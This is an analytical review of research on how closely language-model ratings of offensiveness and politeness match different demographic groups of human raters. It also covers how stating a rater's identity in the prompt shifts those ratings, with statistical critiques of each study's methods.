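All the gaps for GPT-4o and Claude are statistically significant. Sun and colleagues' coefficients show that eight of their nine models are closer to White raters on both tasks. The exception is Tulu 2 7B, whose offensiveness ratings were slightly closer to those of Black raters, although the paper concludes that all nine models are closer to White raters on both tasks. The gap is larger on offensiveness for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, but larger on politeness for six of Sun and colleagues' nine models.

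Unequal group sizes inflate Sun and colleagues' gaps. An email has about five ratings from White people, but often only one from a Black person, and a single rating is a noisy guide to what a group thinks. Suppose both groups hold identical views, the model typically misses those views by 0.6 points, and individual ratings scatter around them by about 1 point, which is roughly what the agreement in POPQUORN implies. The typical miss is then

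- √(0.6² + 1²/5) = 0.75 against an average of five White ratings
- √(0.6² + 1²) = 1.17 against a single Black rating.

This amounts to a gap of about 0.3 points in average absolute error, as large as any that Sun and colleagues found, even though the two groups agree completely. The real artefact is somewhat smaller because some texts have two or more Black raters.

Schäfer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model with individual ratings. The gaps they find could still partly reflect greater disagreement among Black raters, because any single rating is further, on average, from the ratings of a group whose members disagree more. Judging by the number of ratings, the gaps are also based on only about 30 Black raters for offensiveness and 60 for politeness.

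Occhipinti and colleagues tested the effect of group size. They measured match with s, the score from 0 to 1 that compares whole distributions of ratings. At first, models matched White raters better than Black raters, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. They then kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and recalculated the scores. Most of the gap disappeared for base models, and for a few it reversed. The gap shrank for instruction-tuned models, but all of them still matched White raters better. So the gap seems to be real for tuned models, but the published sizes are too large. Before this correction, all 12 tuned models matched White raters better on politeness, and 9 of the 12 did on offensiveness.

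### Five datasets of offensive language

POPQUORN's raters might be unusual, so results from other datasets matter. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human raters on five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o mini's default ratings correlate with each group's average ratings.

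| Dataset | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The gap between Black and White raters was the only one in the same direction in all five datasets. The group that the model matched more closely varied by dataset for men and women, and for Hispanic and White raters.

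As with the Ruddit scores, noise from the small number of Black raters could account for the whole gap in POPQUORN. But it can't easily explain the results for NLPositionality and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where Hispanic raters are nearly as rare as Black raters and the model matches them much better.

Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on all 219,359 individual ratings to see when the model chose exactly the same label as the rater, which it did about 60% of the time. Their coefficients imply that the model matched Black raters about 2 percentage points less often than White raters, and Asian raters about 4 points less often than White raters. These differences are small, but they come from individual ratings, so they aren't affected by noise in group averages.

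### Demographics compared with the difficulty of the text

Demographics explain very little of how well a model matches a given rater. In Schäfer and colleagues' regressions, all rater attributes together explain 1.2% to 1.6% of the variation in distance. Adding the baselines for texts and raters raises this to about 31%. Alipour and colleagues report a pseudo-R-squared, a rough equivalent of explained variation for yes-or-no outcomes, of 0.015 for gender, ethnicity and dataset combined. This figure overstates the role of demographics because part of it comes from differences between the datasets.

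The figure rises to 0.213 when the analysis also includes the difficulty of the text, the rater's sensitivity compared with others who rated the same text, the rater's agreement with their own group, and the label the rater gave. Part of this increase comes from how sensitivity and agreement are defined. Both are calculated from the label that the model has to match, so a rater who gives a typical label will score high on agreement and also be easier to match. The added variables don't explain the gap for Black raters, which grew from about 2 to 3 percentage points when they were included.

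Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, see little risk that models underrepresent particular groups. They compared three models with individual raters on POPQUORN's two rating tasks and two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. They expressed demographic differences as probabilities, where 0.5 means that the model favours neither group, and every result was between 0.46 and 0.55. The favoured group also changed between datasets. Models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on toxicity in NLPositionality.

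The finding that a model agrees less with individual raters when they disagree with each other is close to a mathematical necessity. A model can match all ten raters if they all give a comment a 1, but it can match at most two if the ratings are spread evenly across five labels. We therefore can't tell from this finding which raters the model matches when they disagree.

Grouping all non-White raters together can also hide differences. In Alipour and colleagues' version of NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini's ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with those of Asian raters, almost the same as with White raters, but only 0.41 with those of Black raters. Asian raters provided nearly three times as many labels as Black raters, so a combined group would mostly reflect Asian raters' views. Brown and colleagues also had their models judge toxicity on this dataset, while the people had judged hate speech,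 which is a slightly different question.

All of the studies find small demographic differences, although their conclusions differ. A gap of 0.2 points matters little for one rating, but a company that used the same model to label a million comments would repeat the bias throughout.

### Age, education and gender

The other demographic gaps depend more on the task. Schäfer and colleagues found that both models' ratings were further from those of older raters on offensiveness, but not on politeness. The published increase is 0.01 points per year of age, a heavily rounded figure. For Claude, the two wordings of the prompt gave 0.00 and 0.01, so the true value is probably near 0.005. At that rate, Claude's ratings would be about 0.2 points further from a 70-year-old's than from a 30-year-old's.

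On politeness, both models' ratings were furthest from those of people who had not finished high school. The distance was 0.34 to 0.48 points greater than for people with a high school diploma or a degree. This is the largest gap in the study, but the sample has only 76 ratings from this group, which probably came from three or four people.

Evidence from larger groups also suggests that the education level models match best depends on the task. Occhipinti and colleagues found that all 12 tuned models matched college graduates best on politeness, while 9 of the 12 matched people with a high school education or less best on offensiveness. Brown and colleagues' models also tended to agree more with college-educated raters on politeness and less on offensiveness. Both studies use POPQUORN, however, so their results could reflect peculiarities of the same raters.

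The models' default errors may explain the politeness results. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models rate emails too low on average, and graduates rate emails about 0.15 points lower than people with a high school education. A model whose ratings are too low for every group will be closest to the group that gives the lowest ratings. It would therefore match graduates better even if it had learned nothing specific about how they judge politeness.

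The same reasoning applies to gender. Women rated the emails 0.04 points lower than men, and five of Sun and colleagues' nine models were significantly closer to women on politeness, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. Schäfer and colleagues estimate a similar gap of 0.05 points for GPT-4o and Claude, but it isn't significant because their regression allows for differences between individual raters. Men's and women's average offensiveness ratings are nearly identical, and only one of Sun and colleagues' models was significantly closer to one gender than the other on that task.

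### Error before and after stating an identity

Sun and colleagues tested whether naming an identity in the prompt, such as telling a model to rate as a Black person, could correct a default that favours White raters. They used prompts such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" and measured the change in each model's average error against the named group's ratings. The table counts how many of the nine models became significantly more or less accurate.

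| Identity in the prompt | Offensiveness, better | Offensiveness, worse | Politeness, better | Politeness, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total out of 45** | **25** | **10** | **7** | **19** |

As Sun and colleagues say, the results are inconsistent across tasks and models. But the table shows that stating an identity usually improved the match with raters on offensiveness, especially for White raters, while on politeness it worsened the match more often than it improved it.

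The size of the changes also differs. The average error rose or fell by 0.10 points on offensiveness, but by only 0.03 on politeness. Errors change only when ratings do, so the ratings must have shifted by at least these amounts on average. Schäfer and colleagues found larger shifts on politeness, but these minimums show no sign of that.

Some of the improvements on offensiveness are doubtful because models refused to answer. GPT-3.5 gave no valid rating for 71% of comments when asked how a Black person would rate them, compared with 1% when the prompt stated no identity. Its apparent improvement of 0.18 points for Black raters therefore comes from fewer than a third of the comments. If it refused the most offensive ones, the remaining comments may have been easier to rate. GPT-4 answered every prompt, and its offensiveness ratings did not significantly improve for Black raters. On politeness,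 GPT-4's error rose by 0.13 points for Black raters and fell by 0.11 for Asian raters.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of the recorded attributes on five smaller models, measuring agreement with human ratings using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On politeness, four of the five models matched people best with no identity stated. When the prompt stated the rater's race, kappa fell by about 0.10 for Llama, to 0.252, and by about 0.14 for DeepSeek, to 0.101. On offensiveness, only race improved agreement, and only for Qwen and Mistral. Identity information helped the most models on toxicity, where four of the five did better than with no identity stated. Mistral's kappa, for example, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt stated the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation.

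The comparison favours toxicity, though. Its dataset records eight attributes, which give 255 combinations, whereas the five attributes for politeness give 31. The best of 255 results is more likely to beat the default by luck than the best of 31. The same problem affects Kamruzzaman and colleagues' conclusion that one to three attributes work best and the full set hurts. With eight attributes, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to include them all. The politeness result is more convincing because the default beat all 31 alternatives for four models.

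### Accuracy for individual raters

Hu and Collier gave six large models each rater's full profile and compared each answer with that person's rating. The table shows their results for 600 politeness ratings. R-squared here is the share of variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain.

| Model | Average error, default → with profile | R-squared, default → with profile |
|---|---|---|
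| GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.07 → 1.14 | 0.28 → 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 1.42 → 1.10 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| Tulu 2 70B, preference-tuned | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.35 → 0.33 |

The error fell by 0.05 points on average, which Hu and Collier report as statistically significant. But it fell only for the two Llama models and rose slightly for the other four. It fell most for the base version of Llama, which had by far the largest error by default.

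R-squared did not rise for any model. R-squared ignores constant errors, so if a model rates every email one point too low, adding a point to every rating removes the error but leaves R-squared unchanged. Llama's error and R-squared both fell with the profile, which suggests that the profile corrected how high or low Llama rates emails overall without helping it predict who would rate an email higher or lower.

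The profiles reduced the average error more on two toxicity datasets, by 0.14 and 0.22 points, though R-squared again fell slightly on the second. On irony, where the raters' country matters more, the models' accuracy improved a little. Hu and Collier also grouped texts by how raters disagreed about them. On both toxicity and politeness, profiles tended to help most when people disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A small adjustment can improve the model's answer on such texts, but predicting that one person will give a 0 and another a 4 requires a much larger one.

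### Match with a group's whole range of ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of whose ratings models match before and after an identity is stated. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 available as both base and instruction-tuned versions. The human data were 43,402 ratings from 971 people, covering the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of Twitter posts. Each prompt stated one or two of the rater's gender, age, race and education.

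In an invented example of how their measure works, four Black raters give an email ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 4. The table shows how these ratings accumulate along the scale.

| | Share rating it 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model, default | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Model, asked to rate as a Black person | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The earth mover's distance is the sum of the differences between a model's row and the raters' row. The distance is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 by default and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 when the identity is stated. Dividing each distance by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives s = 0.725 by default and s = 0.875 with the identity, so the match improves by 0.15.

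Stating an identity improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014. Base models spread their probability widely across the five labels, which can raise s by itself. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked how often the model's most likely label was the group's most common one. The improvement on this measure was larger, at 0.032, so the spread alone doesn't explain it.

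Stating an identity improved the match with people's ratings for five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, worsened it for five and made no difference for two. Tuned models still matched people better overall because they were already 0.077 ahead before an identity was stated. Larger tuned models had much better default ratings, but across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with the benefit of stating an identity (r = 0.016).

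The average for tuned models hides large differences between groups and tasks. On offensiveness, match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for both Asian raters and women. It fell most, by 0.087, when the prompt described a Black woman. Since s divides distances by 4, the drop for Black raters is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one step further from their ratings. On intimacy, match clearly fell only for Black raters, by 0.018. On politeness, stating an identity did not reduce match for any minority group, a category in which Occhipinti and colleagues include women.

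The wording of the prompt affects these results, but doesn't explain why stating an identity lowers the match. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interview in which the model states the identity as its own. Interviews produced some of the most accurate survey answers in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, but in their experiment the format lowered the match by a further 0.020 on average. With instruction-tuned models, stating an identity now lowered the match for all 16 groups. The change in format hardly affected base models.

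### Why match fell on offensiveness but not on politeness

By default, models rated the emails' politeness 2.5 on average, while people rated it 3.3. Nearly any identity that raises a model's ratings will therefore bring them closer to people's ratings. The next table applies this default error of −0.8 to the average shifts of tuned models. This assumes that tuned models start from the same default as the models overall. A group's difference is the distance between its average rating and the average of all raters.

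| Identity in the prompt | Group difference | Shift | Distance from the group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Black | +0.11 | +0.01 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 | 0.69 → 0.57 |
| Man | +0.02 | +0.08 | 0.82 → 0.74 |
| Woman | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

Asian raters find the emails less polite than average, but stating that the rater is Asian makes the models rate them more polite. This shift is in the wrong direction for the group, but it brings the models' ratings closer to those of Asian raters because the models rated the emails too low when no identity was stated. Occhipinti and colleagues checked 11 profiles, the five in the table and six that combine race with gender, and only 5 moved politeness ratings in the direction in which the group differs from the average. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes mainly from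 correcting the models' general error.

Stating an identity doesn't move the models further from Black raters, but it does make the models' match with Black and White raters more unequal. In the table, the models start 0.11 points further from Black raters than from White raters and end up 0.30 points further away, because nearly all of the improvement is in how closely they match White raters.

Black raters rate offensiveness 0.21 points above average, and stating that the rater is Black raises tuned models' ratings by 0.32. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that exaggerates a real difference. But exaggeration alone can't explain why the models' ratings then matched Black raters' less closely. If the models' default ratings had agreed with the average rater's, a shift of 0.32 would have narrowed the gap with Black raters from 0.21 to 0.11. The defaults must therefore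 generally have been too high already, in which case even a shift of exactly 0.21 points would have made the match worse.

This reasoning uses averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. For example, stating that the rater is Asian raised tuned models' offensiveness ratings by only 0.04 points on average, but match fell by the equivalent of 0.14 points. Some ratings must have risen and others fallen, with both kinds of change making the match worse.

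Individual models follow the same pattern. The correlation between the rise in a model's ratings and the change in its match was −0.93 on offensiveness and +0.75 on politeness. The fact that stating an identity harmed the match on offensiveness but not on politeness therefore doesn't show that models understand groups' views of politeness better than their views of offensiveness.

Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude shifted more on politeness than on offensiveness, but those from these tuned models shifted slightly more on offensiveness (0.13 points on average, against 0.09 on politeness). The studies measure shifts differently, however. Opposite changes cancel out in Occhipinti and colleagues' averages, while Schäfer and colleagues count every change as positive.

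Sun and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern for match, with more improvements on offensiveness and more harm on politeness. Both studies use POPQUORN, so the difference can't come from the texts, but it might come from the models' default ratings. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, stating that the rater is White lowered offensiveness ratings, which would help any model whose default ratings are too high. That fits the eight improvements for White raters in Sun and colleagues' data. Sun and colleagues' politeness results would make sense if their models did not rate emails too low by default, but they don't report the average ratings needed to check this.

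A simple comparison could show whether stating an identity adds knowledge about the group or only corrects the model's ratings in general. A researcher could use a small set of human ratings to estimate the model's average error, then subtract that error from every default rating. If the ratings given with a stated identity don't match the group's ratings better than the corrected default ratings do, stating the identity has added nothing useful about the group.

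### Predictions averaged over many raters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that researchers underestimate the value of identities when they score predictions for one person at a time. They used three datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and asked models to predict whether each rater would find a text offensive. They scored the predictions for individuals, for demographic groups and for all of a text's raters together. The table gives the averages for nine models used without further training.

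| | No identity | With identity | With identity and reasoning about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Groups, squared error (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All raters, squared error (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Identities make no real difference to predictions for individuals, but clearly reduce the error for groups and for all raters together. Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing the expected squared error for an average of n raters into two parts:

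expected squared error = error in the model's estimate + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variation due to personal quirks. For one person, the second part is large and can hide an improvement in the first. For 80 people, it is close to zero. Their data fit this account, since two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups.

However, the largest improvement is for all raters together, where differences between groups matter least. Some of it could come from averaging. Suppose 40% of raters find a comment offensive, and a model with no identity in the prompt answers "no" for all of them. Its average is 0, and the squared error of that average is 0.16. If adding profiles changes its answer to "yes" for a random 30% of raters, the average becomes 0.3 and the squared error drops to 0.01, even though the model's answers are unrelated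 to who is offended. Testing placebo profiles, with house numbers instead of demographics, would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging.

Wang and colleagues also had the models predict separately how most people would see the text and whether the particular rater would differ from them. Including the rater's identity improved the prediction about most people too, even though that prediction shouldn't depend on who the rater is. The prediction about whether the rater would differ was rarely informative when the prompt only stated the identity, but it became more accurate when the model first reasoned about how the text might affect someone with that background.

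## Why do some tasks respond more than others?

No single explanation accounts for the differences between tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their ratings about 30% more on politeness than on offensiveness, but some other models shifted more on offensiveness with the same texts. Because the order depends on the model, neither the texts nor the human raters can fully explain the difference.

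Mehrotra and colleagues found recent evidence of this when they had eight models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, rate POPQUORN texts with and without a rater's identity in the prompt. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's result for a demographic group and the group's own result.

| Model | Offensiveness, default → with identity | Politeness, default → with identity |
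|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 → 48.4 | 15.5 → 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 → 64.3 | 11.2 → 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 → 14.3 | 5.7 → 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 → 41.4 | 12.0 → 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.1 → 13.1 | 6.6 → 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 → 68.7 | 5.7 → 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 → 18.4 | 6.5 → 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 → 8.2 | 8.2 → 8.3 |

A model's error can't change by more than its ratings do, so these changes show the least the ratings could have shifted. They average 6.3 points on offensiveness and 1.5 on politeness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3 8B account for most of the difference between the two tasks, and without them the averages are 2.1 and 1.5.

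### Room on the scale

People rate the offensiveness of comments at 1.88 on average and the politeness of emails at 3.31. Many offensiveness ratings are therefore near the bottom of the scale and have little room to fall, while most politeness ratings can move in either direction.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a text makes an impression somewhere on a continuous line. The impression varies randomly around a centre m, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rater answers 1 if the impression is below 1.5, 2 if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and so on, with 5 for anything above 4.5. The average rating is then

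1 + Φ(m − 1.5) + Φ(m − 2.5) + Φ(m − 3.5) + Φ(m − 4.5),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose stating an identity moves the centre up by 0.4. If the centre starts at 3.0, the average rating rises by 0.38, from 3.00 to 3.38. If the centre starts at 1.0, the average rises by only 0.23, from 1.38 to 1.61, because many of the impressions that move up are still below 1.5.

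The actual averages are less extreme than this. With centres that produce average ratings of 1.88 and 3.31, the same push adds 0.34 points on offensiveness and 0.37 on politeness. That is a difference of 11%, about a third of the one in GPT-4o and Claude. (The models' own default ratings are what matters here, and they may differ from people's.)

The result also depends on how much the ratings vary. Instruction-tuned models often put most of their probability on one label, so their ratings have a much smaller standard deviation.

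| Push and standard deviation | Change from a centre of 1.0 | Change from a centre of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, standard deviation 1 | +0.23 | +0.38 |
| −0.4, standard deviation 1 | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| +0.4, standard deviation 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| −0.4, standard deviation 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.31 |

Offensiveness ratings that cluster near the bottom of the scale have little room to fall but plenty of room to rise. This should limit shifts mainly for identities that make a model more lenient. Occhipinti and colleagues' tuned models fit this pattern. No single attribute lowered their offensiveness ratings by more than 0.10 points, but one raised them by 0.32. However, that rise was also larger than any of the models' politeness shifts, so a low average doesn't keep all shifts small.

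Ratings already near the top of the scale also have little room to rise. People rated 32% of the comments in Mehrotra and colleagues' sample as offensive, so a model's estimate can be at most 68 points too high. Mistral Large 3 was off by 67 points before the prompt stated an identity, which implies that it rated nearly every comment offensive. That probably explains why stating an identity barely changed its error.

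The placebo prompts are the main problem for this explanation. Limited room on the rating scale should affect a rating in the same way whether the prompt mentions a person's age or their house number. But in Schäfer and colleagues' data, placebos shifted Claude's ratings slightly less on politeness than on offensiveness, and GPT-4o's only slightly more. Limited room therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two tasks that appeared with identities.

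### Disagreement between raters

Perhaps an identity matters most on texts that people disagree about, because several ratings are plausible and a small hint can decide between them. To test a version of this idea, Hu and Collier sorted texts into four types by splitting two measures of disagreement at their medians: entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over many labels, and standard deviation, which is high when ratings are far apart. They took 600 samples of each type from a toxicity dataset, balanced by average rating, and measured how much a rater's profile reduced the average error of four 70-billion-parameter models. They repeated the analysis on POPQUORN's emails.

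The first four columns below show their example ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, with the entropy and standard deviation of each set. The last column shows how a model's average error changes if all its ratings fall from 3 to 2, regardless of the rater.

| Ratings | Kind of disagreement | Entropy, in bits | Standard deviation | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | Rare and slight | 0.72 | 0.40 | −1.0 |
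| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | Frequent and slight | 1.52 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Frequent and wide | 2.32 | 1.41 | −0.2 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 | Two opposing camps | 0.97 | 1.96 | +0.2 |

Profiles helped most on texts where people disagreed often but slightly. For toxicity, the improvement on these texts was significantly larger than on each of the other three types. For politeness, it was also the largest, though not significantly so in every comparison, and the improvement was smallest on texts that split people into two opposing camps.

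One possible reason is that slight disagreement calls for only small adjustments. The last column of the table suggests another, because a general correction that ignores the rater also helps more with slight disagreement than with wide disagreement, and helps least with opposing camps. The exception is texts on which people nearly agree. The correction helps most there in the table, but a capable model's default rating is probably already close to the consensus on such texts, which leaves little to correct. For two of the four models, both versions of Llama 2, profiles reduced the error in politeness ratings without helping to predict who would rate an email higher. Some of the pattern may therefore have nothing to do with identity. The pattern also concerns how closely the model's ratings match people's, so a large shift in the wrong direction would count as a failure.

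Beck and colleagues came closer to testing shift. They checked whether a model's labels varied more across the stated identities for texts on which human raters disagreed more. The correlation was statistically significant but tiny, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that in 53.5% of pairs of texts, the text that divided people more also divided the model's simulated raters more, compared with 50% by chance. Their measure of disagreement, variance divided by the mean, also depends on where the ratings fall on the scale. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 receive a score over three times as high as ratings of 4, 4 and 5, although the raters disagree equally.

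The link looks stronger between whole datasets. After the rough correction for the number of labels, datasets with lower human agreement tend to have more changed labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But this is mostly due to the Diaz sentiment and DP toxicity datasets, and the correlation among the other five is only about 0.2.

Beck and colleagues also suggest using differences between simulated raters to find texts that people will disagree about. Their best model for this, the largest Flan-T5, had an average F1 score of 0.62, and the scores were generally highest on the two datasets with the lowest human agreement. However, always predicting disagreement gives a high F1 score when disagreement is common. If people disagree on 90% of texts, this strategy scores 0.95.

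Disagreement doesn't explain the gap in GPT-4o and Claude either. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is lower for offensiveness (0.29) than for politeness (0.43), so if disagreement made models easier to move, the offensiveness ratings should have shifted more. Part of the difference in alpha comes from how varied the texts are. Combining alpha with the spread of average ratings that Sun and colleagues report gives a more direct estimate of disagreement. Individual ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of about 1.04 points for offensiveness and 0.96 for politeness. People in POPQUORN therefore disagree only slightly more about offensiveness, which Mehrotra and colleagues call the more subjective concept.

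### Real differences between groups

If models had learned how groups differ, demographic information should shift their ratings most on the task where the groups differ most. Human raters' attributes explain about twice as much of the variation in offensiveness ratings as in politeness ratings, but GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings shift more on politeness.

In POPQUORN, demographic attributes explain 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings, and both shares may be too small for models to pick up. Hu and Collier gave models the profiles of 600 respondents to an American election survey and had them answer 21 questions, each with two sets of attributes. One of the best models captured 81% of the variation that a regression on the same attributes could explain. But when the attributes explained less than 10% of the variation in the answers, the models often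 captured almost none of it. The difference between POPQUORN's two shares would therefore probably not affect a model's ratings.

Claude's politeness ratings did not shift most for the age groups that differ most from the average rater. People over 65 rate emails only 0.02 points higher than the average rater, while people aged 18 to 24 rate them 0.19 points lower. Yet Claude's rating shifted most for people over 65 (0.26) and least for the youngest group (0.16). A default rating close to a young person's might explain the small shift for the youngest group, but it would not explain why the rating shifted only 0.18 for people aged 25 to 29, who rate emails 0.29 points higher than the youngest group does.

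A stated identity can also bring a model's ratings closer to people's even when the groups hardly differ. Of Kamruzzaman and colleagues' five models, only Gemma matched people's politeness ratings better with an identity than without one. Its two most helpful attributes were occupation (a kappa of 0.411) and gender (0.408), although gender has almost no effect on how people rate the emails. With only five attributes, the study's rank correlations for politeness (e.g. 0.70 for Qwen and −0.50 for DeepSeek) are too uncertain to settle the question.

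Models could still respond to false stereotypes about how groups differ, which can shift ratings a lot even where real people agree. This would explain why the shifts don't follow actual group differences, but not why the stereotypes would be stronger for politeness in some models and for offensiveness in others.

### Status, distance and broken norms

Sun and colleagues say that politeness concerns status and distance between people, while offensiveness means breaking a social norm. A text can be impolite without being offensive. For example, few people would take offence at a blunt request like "Send me the file".

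The best-known theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They argue that people want others to approve of them and to leave them free to act, and that requests and criticism threaten one or both of these wishes. The seriousness of the threat is

distance between the speaker and the hearer + the hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition.

The speaker needs to be more polite as the total increases. "Send me the file" may be fine from a manager to an assistant but rude from an assistant to a manager.

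Offence depends more on which norm the text breaks and whom it targets. Pei and Jurgens cite research showing that young people avoid swearing in front of older people but not among themselves. They also cite work on subtle slights against women, which researchers could detect only by modelling the difference between men's and women's ratings.

These ideas suggest that identity should affect the two tasks differently. Age, occupation and education all hint at a person's status, so they could slightly change the politeness rating of almost any email. An identity might change offensiveness ratings a lot for the few comments about that person's group and hardly at all for the rest. For example, if ratings shift by a full point on 10% of comments and by an average of 0.1 on the other 90%, the overall average shift is 0.19. This matches GPT-4o's average on offensiveness, but small changes spread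 over all the comments could produce the same figure. Researchers could tell the two patterns apart by comparing the shifts on comments that mention the rater's group with the shifts on comments that don't.

Some of the human data fit the politeness theory. Graduates' lower politeness ratings would make sense if people of higher status expect more politeness, as Pei and Jurgens suggest. But the effect of age is harder to explain. Older people find the emails more polite than the youngest raters do, though they should find them less polite if they expect more deference.

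The age difference may have more to do with conventional phrases. Mehrotra and colleagues found three themes in the wording that people aged 50 and over rated differently from younger people: requests for information, hopeful remarks such as looking forward to a meeting, and polite closings. In politeness theory, such phrases soften a demand or show goodwill, but age groups may simply be used to different conventions.

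The evidence from models is also mixed. Claude's larger politeness shifts for older, retired and highly educated people could reflect assumptions about status, but GPT-4o had a similar gap between the tasks without this pattern. The prompts named no sender, so if such assumptions caused the politeness shifts, saying that the email came from a colleague should reduce them. Mehrotra and colleagues did say this in their politeness prompts, and most of their models' errors changed little. But they used different models and a different measure from Schäfer and colleagues, so a direct test would have to compare prompts that differ only in whether they say the email came from a colleague.

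There is little evidence on whether models change their ratings when told that the rater belongs to the group a text targets. Mehrotra and colleagues also used a collection of tweets about Brexit that three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people had labelled for hate speech. GPT-OSS 120B got 15% to 23% of the labels wrong for both groups, whether or not the prompt stated the rater's group. Its error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, six raters are too few to represent their groups, and the model's labels can differ even when its error rates are similar.

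### Training and refusals

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the effect of an identity depends on how a developer trained the model. This could explain why the order of the tasks changes from one model to another. Even between two models from the same company, the effect can differ: an identity raised offensiveness error by 19.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The amount of instruction tuning doesn't explain the differences in Beck and colleagues' regression, which controls for model size. Flan-T5, tuned on 1,836 tasks, had about 80% higher odds of changing a label than Dolly-V2, whose tuning data covered seven kinds of task. OPT-IML, tuned on 1,991 tasks, had about half the odds of Dolly-V2. When the regression controlled for family, larger models changed their labels more often.

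Safety training might affect offensiveness ratings in particular, because it teaches models to be careful with abusive language and statements about minorities. This caution sometimes makes a model refuse to answer. The table gives the share of prompts for which Sun and colleagues received no valid rating.

| Model | Offensiveness, no identity → Black | Politeness, no identity → Black |
|---|---|---|
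| GPT-3.5 | 1.3% → 71.1% | 0.1% → 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% → 24.3% | 0.4% → 3.6% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 2.0% → 20.0% | 1.7% → 9.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-3.5, Mistral and Tulu refused most often when the prompt combined a racial identity with an offensive text. If a model refuses to rate the comments whose ratings an identity would have changed most, the measured shift in its offensiveness ratings will be too small. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) proposes separating the causes of refusal by varying the identity (15 in total), the task, the prompt and the model. One of its tasks is natural language inference, whose logical content should give a model no reason to refuse.

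Refusals can't explain the gap in GPT-4o and Claude, because Schäfer and colleagues got only 22 unusable answers from GPT-4o and three from Claude in all their experiments. Fourteen of GPT-4o's were for Polish texts. Claude's three involved the names of famous actors, which triggered its safeguard against reproducing copyrighted text.

Safety training could also make a model give offensive texts the same rating whatever demographic information it receives, without refusing. If so, that information should shift tuned models' ratings much less than base models' on offensiveness, and about as much on politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues found the opposite. After tuning, the shifts were smaller on politeness and almost unchanged on offensiveness. But they averaged signed shifts, so their results would miss a reduction in upward and downward shifts that cancel out.

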